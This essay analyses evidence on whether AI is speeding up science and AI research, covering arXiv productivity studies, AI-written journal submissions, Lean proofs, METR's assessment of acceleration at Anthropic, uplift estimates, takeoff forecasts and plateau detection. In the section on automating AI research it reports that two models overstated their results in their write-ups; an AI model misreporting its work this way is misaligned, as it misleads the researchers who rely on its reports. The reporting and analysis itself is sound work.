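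The method of dating adoption inflated these figures. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, show that output would seem to rise even if AI had no effect. Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, and a detector flags 30% of papers at random. The month before the first flagged paper contains no flagged papers, so the author tends to have posted less that month. If papers arrive at random, the average for such months is 0.7 papers. Afterwards output returns to its usual average of 1, which looks like a gain of 43%.

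When Renault and colleagues repeated the original analysis, output seemed to rise by about 43% after the first paper flagged as AI-assisted. But it also seemed to rise by about 45% after the first abstract containing an ordinary word such as "data" or "paper". They even found an apparent gain of about 12% when they applied the AI detector to a period before ChatGPT existed.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that this distortion is real but show that it doesn't explain the whole rise. When they flagged papers at random as often as their detector did, the apparent rise for real AI users was still about 13% or 20% larger than the one random flagging produced, depending on how strict the detector was. They also identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and found that their output was 17 to 25% higher in the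 first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, though this includes any general growth in submissions. A cautious comparison that included future adopters in the control group gave a rise of only 7%.

None of these comparisons rules out that people take up AI when they have more to write. Even so, a gain of 7 to 25% seems more believable than 36% for arXiv authors using the models of 2023 and early 2024. If every author had adopted AI and gained 25%, submissions would be 25% above trend, but in September 2026 they were 63% above it. The gain per adopter has therefore probably grown since early 2024, unless AI has led many new people to write papers.

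### When good prose stops being a good sign

Editors used to learn something about a paper's quality from its prose. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of abstracts by the length of their sentences and words. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with its help. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Difficult prose used to take effort, and someone who made that effort had often taken care over the research too, but now anyone can produce such prose in seconds with AI.

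*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, including rejected papers, which studies of published work can't include. The journal received 42% more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous two years. A detection program scored each abstract by how much of it AI seemed to have written. The table covers papers submitted after the release of ChatGPT.

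| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors had to go through about 32 heavily AI-written papers to find one that deserved an invitation to revise, the usual route to publication, compared with about eight papers written with little or no AI. The 3.2% invitation rate for heavily AI-written papers is probably a little too low, because 46 of them had gone to reviewers and were still awaiting a decision. If those 46 do as well as the ones already decided, the rate will end up just under 5%.

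When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer had a significant effect on editors' decisions. The gap therefore seems to come largely from who relies heavily on AI, not from AI making a good researcher's paper worse. Newcomers to the journal relied heavily on AI more often, and heavily AI-written submissions rose most at business schools that seem to reward staff for the number of papers they publish in listed journals.

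If the additional arXiv papers were also only about a third as likely to be good as ordinary ones, 63% more papers would mean about 21% more good papers. Management research is a poor guide to physics or computer science, so the true figure could be quite different. But the additional papers probably show a similar drop in quality wherever employers reward people for the number of papers they write.

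### Four measures of quality

Researchers usually judge papers by expert ratings, acceptance, citations or replication, in which other scientists repeat the work. The delays in the table are rough estimates because they vary widely between fields.

| Measure | Usual delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | Weeks or months | Experts disagree, and some let AI write their reviews |
| Acceptance by a journal or conference | Months to two years | Depends on how many places there are |
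| Citations | Several years | Rise with the number of papers, and AI changes what authors cite |
| Replication | Months or years, if anyone tries | Expensive, and a trivial result can pass |

Acceptance rates can fall without any change in quality. If a journal publishes 100 papers a year and submissions rise from 1,000 to 1,420, its acceptance rate falls from 10% to 7%, even if the new papers are as good as the old ones. Acceptance also takes time, and some preprints were only a few months old when Kusumegi and colleagues checked in June 2024 whether they had been published.

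AI is also changing expert ratings. Gartenberg and colleagues found that reviewers increasingly submitted AI-written reports, which focused more on theory and less on data. If authors and reviewers use similar models, a high rating may partly reflect the models' tendency to rate text like their own more highly.

Unlike acceptance rates, citation counts can rise simply because more papers are written. If twice as many papers appear and each still cites 40 others, the total number of citations doubles, and older work will collect more of them without being any better. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that AI adopters cited slightly newer and less famous work than before. This may be good for science, but it makes citation counts from before and after the change harder to compare.

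Replication gives the strongest evidence that a finding is true, but it can't show whether anyone needed the result. Replicating a computational paper may take an afternoon, while repeating a clinical trial can take years.

Because of these delays, we can't yet judge most papers written with the models of late 2026. A better early measure would be to have experts rate random samples of papers every year without telling them when the papers were written. Including older papers in each sample would show whether the experts' standards had changed.

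### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can settle one part of quality, correctness, much faster by writing a proof in Lean. In this programming language, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the assumptions. The check is the same whether the proof came from a famous professor or an AI system.

But the kernel doesn't check whether the assumptions are right. If two of them contradict each other, any statement follows from them, and the kernel will accept the proof. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes that an AI system translate a scientist's question into Lean and list every assumption it had to add. The scientist would approve or reject each one, and the kernel would check the reasoning that follows. The aim is to bring machine checking to other sciences, where researchers otherwise have to redo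 the work to find out whether an AI system has made something up.

Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is important. A computer can prove a million correct sums in seconds, and each would pass the same check as a major theorem. The number of proofs is an even worse measure of progress than the number of papers, because writing a paper used to take some human effort.

The most famous results of 2026 avoid this problem because mathematicians had long agreed that the questions were important. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

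By July, someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. A map is a rule that moves each point in space to another point. According to the conjecture, a map made from polynomials such as x² + 3y can always be reversed by another polynomial map if it scales small volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere. Mathematicians can check the counterexample by calculating this factor and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

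A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, describes how closely the prime numbers follow their expected average pattern.

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) mentions hundreds of AI-generated results that OpenAI released on October 6. These will take longer to assess. Their release on a single day also can't show how quickly OpenAI is producing results, because the company may have been collecting them for months.

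Even when a result is important, AI's contribution depends on what mathematicians would have done without it. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI companies have been accused of scooping academics with their proofs. If a mathematician was about to publish the same theorem, AI has brought it forward by a few months, which is worth much less than proving a theorem that nobody else was close to.

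### Old problems and new ones

The Erdős, Jacobian and Riemann problems were about 80, 87 and 167 years old. If AI were clearing a backlog, as it did with historical ciphers, we would expect it to solve long-standing problems like these within a short period. But people notice famous problems most, so the ages of the best-known ones may not be typical of the rest.

These results also raise new questions. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that the number of unit distances can't grow faster than about *n* to the power 4/3. Erdős's much lower estimate was wrong, so they now need to find the true rate between the two. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture leaves the two-dimensional case open. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and its proof brought a large, one-time gain by immediately establishing those that depend on no other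 unproven assumption.

Mathematicians could test whether AI is mostly working through old problems by recording when each problem was posed and when AI solved it. If AI is mostly solving old problems, the number of solutions should fall between model releases, and recently posed problems should make up a growing share of those solved. If new results keep creating good problems that AI can solve, the number should not fall.

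The new problems would have to be worth solving, since AI can produce questions as easily as papers. Scientists already use it to come up with questions. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring possible research directions often asked it to propose what to investigate.

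### More ideas than scientists can test

Outside mathematics, more ideas can mean a bigger backlog of untested ones. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, more than three times the average for American workers who use it. They put most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

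A laboratory that has more ideas but can't run more tests will discover more only if it can tell which ideas are best. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study hadn't measured the quality of the hypotheses in these backlogs, but suspected that many were worth considering. AI might help rank them, but researchers would still have to choose between an easy test of a minor idea and an expensive test of one that could matter more.

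Scientists also spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its work. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. In the study by Liao and colleagues, scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise, so experienced researchers may have to do much of the checking themselves.

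The survey's figures are all scientists' own estimates, and programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Hall adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Such a sample could exaggerate the time saved, but it doesn't obviously explain why so many of the scientists have more hypotheses than they can test.

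Checking is slowest in fields that depend on laboratory experiments, such as biology. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who builds automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that machines can still do only a limited range of real experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Codreanu expects AI to speed up discovery first in fields where researchers can test ideas on a computer, although they may still run short of computing power or good data.

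Scientists may respond by choosing questions that are easier to check. About half of those surveyed said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also reported greater ambition and broader research plans. The University of Chicago describes related research that found AI tools expand what individual scientists can do but narrow the range of topics scientists collectively focus on. If so, the number of papers could grow while researchers neglect some of the questions that most need answers.

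Codreanu doesn't expect the need for human checking to disappear in the short or medium term, even if models become very good, because clinical tests and repeated experiments are part of how science works. Automated laboratories could still make checking much faster. If they do, the backlog of hypotheses should start to shrink even while scientists keep adding to it, and more hypotheses should end in confirmed discoveries.

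## Is AI research itself speeding up?

AI researchers can test many of their ideas on a computer, so slow laboratory work holds them back less than it does biologists. They also build the tools they use. If a takeoff has begun anywhere, AI models should be improving faster than before, and AI itself should be a large part of the reason.

AI companies hold most of the data that could show whether AI research is speeding up. The best outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

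### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29, holding about fifteen interviews and going through records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

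The main measurement covers both public and unreleased models. It uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the day most employees got access. METR worked from Anthropic's scores and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

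| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one. The figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4, and METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the 1.4 figure misleading.

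METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for this and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role. METR thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

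Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't verify that finding.

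There is some reason to trust METR over Anthropic's own summaries. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

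### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Even if AI has only doubled the pace of progress, it may have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that it has sped them up roughly tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. She derives the tenfold estimate from the doubling in three steps.

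Cotra separates software progress from hardware progress. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each triples every year, for a combined 9-fold improvement. Doubling the overall pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold improvement. If training compute still only triples, the algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which used to take three years, so software progress must be three times as fast. If software had contributed two thirds of the old progress instead of half, it would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

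Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't give them more chips. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas function in which labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important. The pace of software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace, researchers have made fifteen months' worth of progress. The ideas that remain are as hard as those they would otherwise have faced nine months later, when the company would have had more people and chips. To keep up the pace, AI has to make up for those missing people and chips, and Cotra thinks this may bring the uplift to about 10.

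A tenfold uplift at Anthropic is an extreme claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in the spring, called even a fourfold uplift very unlikely. It defined a fourfold uplift as AI help that is as valuable as having all technical employees do four hours of work in every hour, meetings included, without AI. Ten extra colleagues per researcher would achieve less than a tenfold uplift, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate.

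The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to smaller accelerations, assuming software contributed between half and two thirds of the old progress. For comparison, taking 80% of a doubling gives about 1.7 or 1.8.

| Overall pace due to AI | Pace of software progress | Uplift, before ideas get harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 |
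| 1.7 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 |

The second step is the weakest. If labour had a weight of 0.7 in the Cobb–Douglas function, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would need an uplift of only 3.7, while a weight of 0.3 would require 21. If labour replaced computing power less easily, with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software progress, so AI couldn't have caused a 2.5-fold increase by adding labour. So if METR is right about both the pace and AI's role, scarce chips have held back research less than many people expected, or AI has helped researchers learn more from each experiment.

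Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. This is weak support, since the figure comes from informal Slack polls. METR gave the polls little weight because staff had put little thought into their answers. In May 2026, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and developers in METR's first trial had also overestimated how much AI helped them. Kwa's formula, applied to Anthropic's code output in the third quarter, gives an uplift of about 4 to 12. These figures fit an uplift of several times better than no uplift, but 10 is only one of many values that fit.

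### A faster constant pace or a compounding loop

If the pace of progress has doubled and stays at that level, models will improve much faster than before, but there will be no takeoff. METR's estimate comes from about one year of faster progress, and a year is too short to tell whether the pace is still rising.

In the feedback equation, research effort must keep growing just to hold the pace of progress constant, because ideas become harder to find. If the uplift stayed at 10, the pace would gradually fall back towards what growth in staff and chips can support. The pace stays doubled only if the uplift keeps rising, and it accelerates only if the uplift rises faster still.

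The next four quarters should look different in each case. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts AECI's recent trend at 29 points a year, or about 7.3 a quarter. That would make the old trend about 15 points a year. The table uses invented percentages, with the pace falling by 10% a quarter in the first case and rising by 17% a quarter in the last, which would almost double it again within a year.

| Quarter | Points gained if AI's help stops improving | Points gained at a constant pace | Points gained if the loop compounds |
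|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 13.8 |
| **Total** | **22** | **29** | **44** |

After two quarters, the last two columns differ by only four points. Two versions that dprkay believes are early and later releases of the same model already differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points. After four quarters, the gap is 15 points, which is half a year of progress at the current pace and should be easy to see.

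The first evidence since METR's study suggests that progress is speeding up. In December, Anthropic published results for three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a marked jump in overall capability from Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, to the November model. But a single model can be above the trend by luck, and new records would appear every few months even at a constant pace.

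A second test is how much the uplift grows for each point on the index. If the uplift went from 1 to 10 while AECI rose by 29 points, it grew by about 8% per point. Cunningham and colleagues' rough threshold for self-sustaining acceleration was 15% per point, so on these figures the acceleration would not yet sustain itself. Their index may be scaled slightly differently from Anthropic's. The current rate could also be higher than the average, because most of the uplift may have come in the past few months, over fewer points.

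The price of computing is another indicator. Todd argued in the spring that if AI workers become more valuable, companies will bid up the price of the chips that run them. That price used to fall by about 30% a year but had just risen by 30% in four months. Demand from ordinary customers for coding tools could also raise it, so a rise is weaker evidence for a takeoff than a fall would be against one. If chips became cheap again, it would be hard to believe that each one could do the work of several good researchers.

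Anthropic might also slow down on purpose. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. If companies agreed to hold back and progress then levelled off in 2027, nobody could tell from the index alone whether the loop had been too weak.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Acceleration in AI research is a feedback loop only if AI is causing it. When Todd reviewed the evidence in spring 2026, the main sign of acceleration was a single model, Claude Mythos, which seemed to represent six months of progress in two. He thought the most likely explanations were that Mythos was a fluke, that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, or that it had made an unusually large training run. He doubted that AI was the cause, because he thought researchers' uplift from AI was closer to 1.6 than to the 4 they reported. He calculated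 that an uplift of 1.6 would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Later models have made it less likely that the acceleration is a fluke. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with the same slope before and after, fits the public models alone, but says it does not fit once the internal models are included. dprkay gets a good fit with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. If that is right, part of the 1.9-fold acceleration was a one-time gain and the lasting increase in pace is smaller.

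A large training run could still account for that jump. Todd suspected a large run because Mythos cost customers about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. If so, later models should have returned to the old trend, because a company can't make its models five times larger every few months. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. Kaplan also says algorithms have contributed most of the growth in capability in recent years.

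"Most" allows for exceptions, and Mythos may be one. Kaplan's figures cover training runs but not the experiments that lead up to them, and he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for research. Together with METR's finding on training compute, his figures make it unlikely that larger runs explain all of the year's progress, but they don't show that AI found the better algorithms.

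The catching-up explanation has held up best. In the spring, Mythos was ahead of the trend for Anthropic's own models but roughly on trend compared with OpenAI's and Google's. METR's figures show the same difference, at 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist uses this to object specifically to METR's conclusion. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in pace in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI began training models to reason at length through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. The pace of Anthropic's models didn't change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. People attribute the second speedup to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024 to explain the first. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning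 training a year later. nostalgebraist argues that if AI research had sped up twice, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't.

This fits the timing and METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It would imply a faster constant pace rather than a feedback loop. But it can't address the redacted evidence that persuaded METR that AI is now the main cause.

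OpenAI's data give a partial check. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The models were measured before the reinforcement-learning stage, so a delayed benefit from reasoning training can't directly explain the speedup. Nostalgebraist credits OpenAI with using the new methods first, so catching up with those methods can't explain it either.

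But the new slope covers less than a year and one kind of text. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic but not at OpenAI, so OpenAI may have trained much larger models. The fact that this error is falling seven times as fast also doesn't mean that research is going seven times as fast, since nobody knows how much a given drop improves useful abilities. The OpenAI data weaken the idea that only Anthropic has sped up, but they don't show what caused the change.

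### What AI can do without the researchers

For a feedback loop in AI research to keep compounding, AI will eventually have to supply ideas as well as labour. AI has done badly in tests of this so far. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though the method was not new to them.

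Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents two research questions from other scientists' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those scientists rejected both results.

These are only three research problems, and Anthropic's internal models may be stronger than the ones tested. The failures are consistent with METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Bot Mutiny reports that staff described "signs of life". AI can speed up research a great deal when people choose the questions and spot the bad answers.

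The failures make a tenfold uplift harder to believe. Suppose AI did nine tenths of a researcher's former work instantly and gave no help with the rest. The researcher would finish projects ten times as fast. So for a tenfold uplift, the work AI can't speed up must have taken at most a tenth of researchers' time, unless they can replace some of it with more of something else. For example, they might run a hundred small experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. But that would use more chips, which Cotra assumes in the calculation are scarce.

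Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. If that 26% had taken no human time and AI had not helped with anything else, researchers would have got 1.35 times as much done (1 / 0.74). Most of any larger increase would therefore have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

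The growth in this share is more striking than its size. According to Mowshowitz, Todd has projected Anthropic's figures forward and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. He considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, and Epoch AI's results suggest that inventing new methods may be among the last tasks to be automated.

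### Forecasts after METR's assessment

Few forecasters had expected so much acceleration so soon. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, derives from METR's estimates that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive of the forecasts the group had published less than three months before METR's report gave less than a 4% chance of progress going at least that fast by November 2026.

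In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their group's forecasts within a week. They focus on the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50%. All of them now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

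| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

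The methods agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because nearly all of them use Anthropic's data or METR's estimates from those data. The last method also keeps only the model runs that match what happened, even though the model gave that outcome less than a 4% chance. This assumes that something unlikely happened, when the model may instead be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for ways their model might be wrong but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the runs to match a more modest acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

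The straight-line forecast gives 2027 just by continuing the recent pace, without assuming a compounding loop. Cotra goes further in her subtitle by supposing that the acceleration compounds, which on a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year.

If nostalgebraist is right, AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, and the full model's February date loses most of its support. The straight-line forecast would not be affected, since it depends on how fast models are improving, not why. But it assumes that research judgement will keep improving at the recent pace until it exceeds that of the best people. Epoch AI could test that assumption directly by repeating its experiment with each new model and a human method that the model has not seen.

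## Why a coming plateau is hard to see

Forecasters who extend a trend in a straight line assume that no ceiling is near. Early data can't confirm this, because a ceiling hardly slows growth until output reaches a sizeable fraction of it.

### A brake of 2%

Another way to write the logistic equation is

dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K)

Here k is the growth rate without a ceiling, and A/K, the current level as a fraction of the ceiling, is the proportion by which the ceiling slows growth. When A is at 2% of the ceiling, growth is 2% slower, so a quantity that would have doubled over the next year grows 1.96-fold instead. If each measurement has an error of about 5%, the ratio between two of them has an error of about 7%, which is too large for anyone to distinguish 1.96-fold growth from doubling.

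More measurements help only a little in spotting a coming plateau. The table shows two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. The second starts 2% higher and has a growth rate k of 0.66 instead of 0.69.

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Second curve divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 3.81 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 7.48 | 7.34 | 0.98 |
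| 4 | 13.9 | 14.1 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 26.9 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 39.3 | 50.8 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 72.1 | 167 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 429 | 4.7 |

The curves stay within 2% of each other for the first five readings because the lower k makes up for the weaker slowing effect, so both fit data with 5% errors equally well. The gap becomes obvious only in year 6, when the first curve is already at 39% of its ceiling and about to pass its inflection point, where the yearly increase is largest.

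Real limits may give even less warning. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains that the logistic brake depends on a specific assumption. In an epidemic, the assumption is that people mix at random, so once half the population is infected, half of the people an infected person meets already have the disease, and it spreads half as fast. Other brakes can be absent at first and then come on suddenly. For example, if a company's reviewers have spare time, they can check twice as much code without delay, but delays start once that time is used up.

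### Forecasts that put the turning point too close

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, studied forecasts made with S-shaped curves, mainly using simulated data for which they knew the right answer. In one test, they simulated a contagion and fitted a logistic curve to the number of cases at successive dates. Until the real inflection point, around day 20, the fits tended to place it close to the date of the forecast, so a forecaster would have kept predicting that growth was about to slow.

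In another test, they took five points from before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. The result looks better than it is because they had assumed in advance that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, and the midpoint of that range is the right answer. A real forecaster also has only one set of data, so can't average 500 estimates.

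Forecasts of a peak can be badly wrong. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and people went on predicting an imminent peak while production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 infections would peak that October and total 14.12 million, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

A curve fit that predicts a plateau soon is therefore weak evidence of one. Before the inflection point, estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating them as a lower bound unless there is reason to think growth will start slowing early. They also mention a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once a quantity passes a third of its ceiling, but they trust it only if the ceiling is known from independent evidence. The Census Bureau's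 figure of 25% of firms using AI would fall short of that threshold even if we knew that every firm would eventually adopt it.

### Measuring what would run out

The better approach is to ask what would cause the brake and measure that directly. For AI-assisted output, it could be a shortage of unreached users, solvable problems, reviewers' hours, computing power or electricity. If the supply is fixed and use grows exponentially,

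time until the supply runs out = doubling time × log₂(supply ÷ current use)

Suppose a company's reviewers have 1,000 hours a week, reviewing AI-written code takes 125 of them, and that figure doubles every four months. The supply is eight times current use, so the hours will run out after three doublings, or 12 months. If the reviewers actually have 2,000 hours, they will run out only four months later. Even a rough count of the hours therefore gives a useful estimate of when the limit will arrive, whereas the amount of code would grow exponentially until then, with no sign of the limit.

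Supplies can grow too. If the company doubled its reviewing capacity every year, the code would use up the available hours after 18 months instead of 12. From then on, the amount of reviewed code could double only once a year, so growth would slow sharply but not stop. The same applies to a backlog of unsolved problems if new ones keep being added.

*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, applied this kind of reasoning to AI training. Its author thought companies had made rapid progress by spending a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, and expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027 once that share became large. If the share were 1% and grew tenfold a year, it would reach 100% in two years, and the computing power spent on reinforcement learning could then grow only as fast as the total. Outsiders would need to know the share to predict accurately when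 the slowdown would come.

### Breaks in level and breaks in slope

When a series does change course, a statistical test can help show whether it has jumped once or started to grow at a different rate. A common version fits the equation

ln A = a + bt + cD + dD(t − T) + error

T is the date of the change, and D is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. The constant c measures a break in level, and d measures a break in slope. A completed step change gives a positive c and a d of zero. A plateau gives a negative d, and a takeoff requires a positive d followed by further increases in slope.

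A jump appears in full in the first observation after it, but the effect of a change in slope builds up over time. Growth that is one percentage point a month faster puts the level 1% above the old trend after one month and about 6% above it after six. The table shows how many monthly observations each test needs after the break if measurements have independent 5% errors and the old trend is known exactly. A change counts as detected if its estimated size is at least twice the standard error.

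| Change | Observations needed if no other change is possible | Observations needed if level and slope may both have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of 10% | 1 | 6 |
| Jump of 5% | 4 | 18 |
| Jump of 2.5% | 16 | 66 |
| Growth changes by 2 points a month | 4 | 7 |
| Growth changes by 1 point a month | 7 | 11 |
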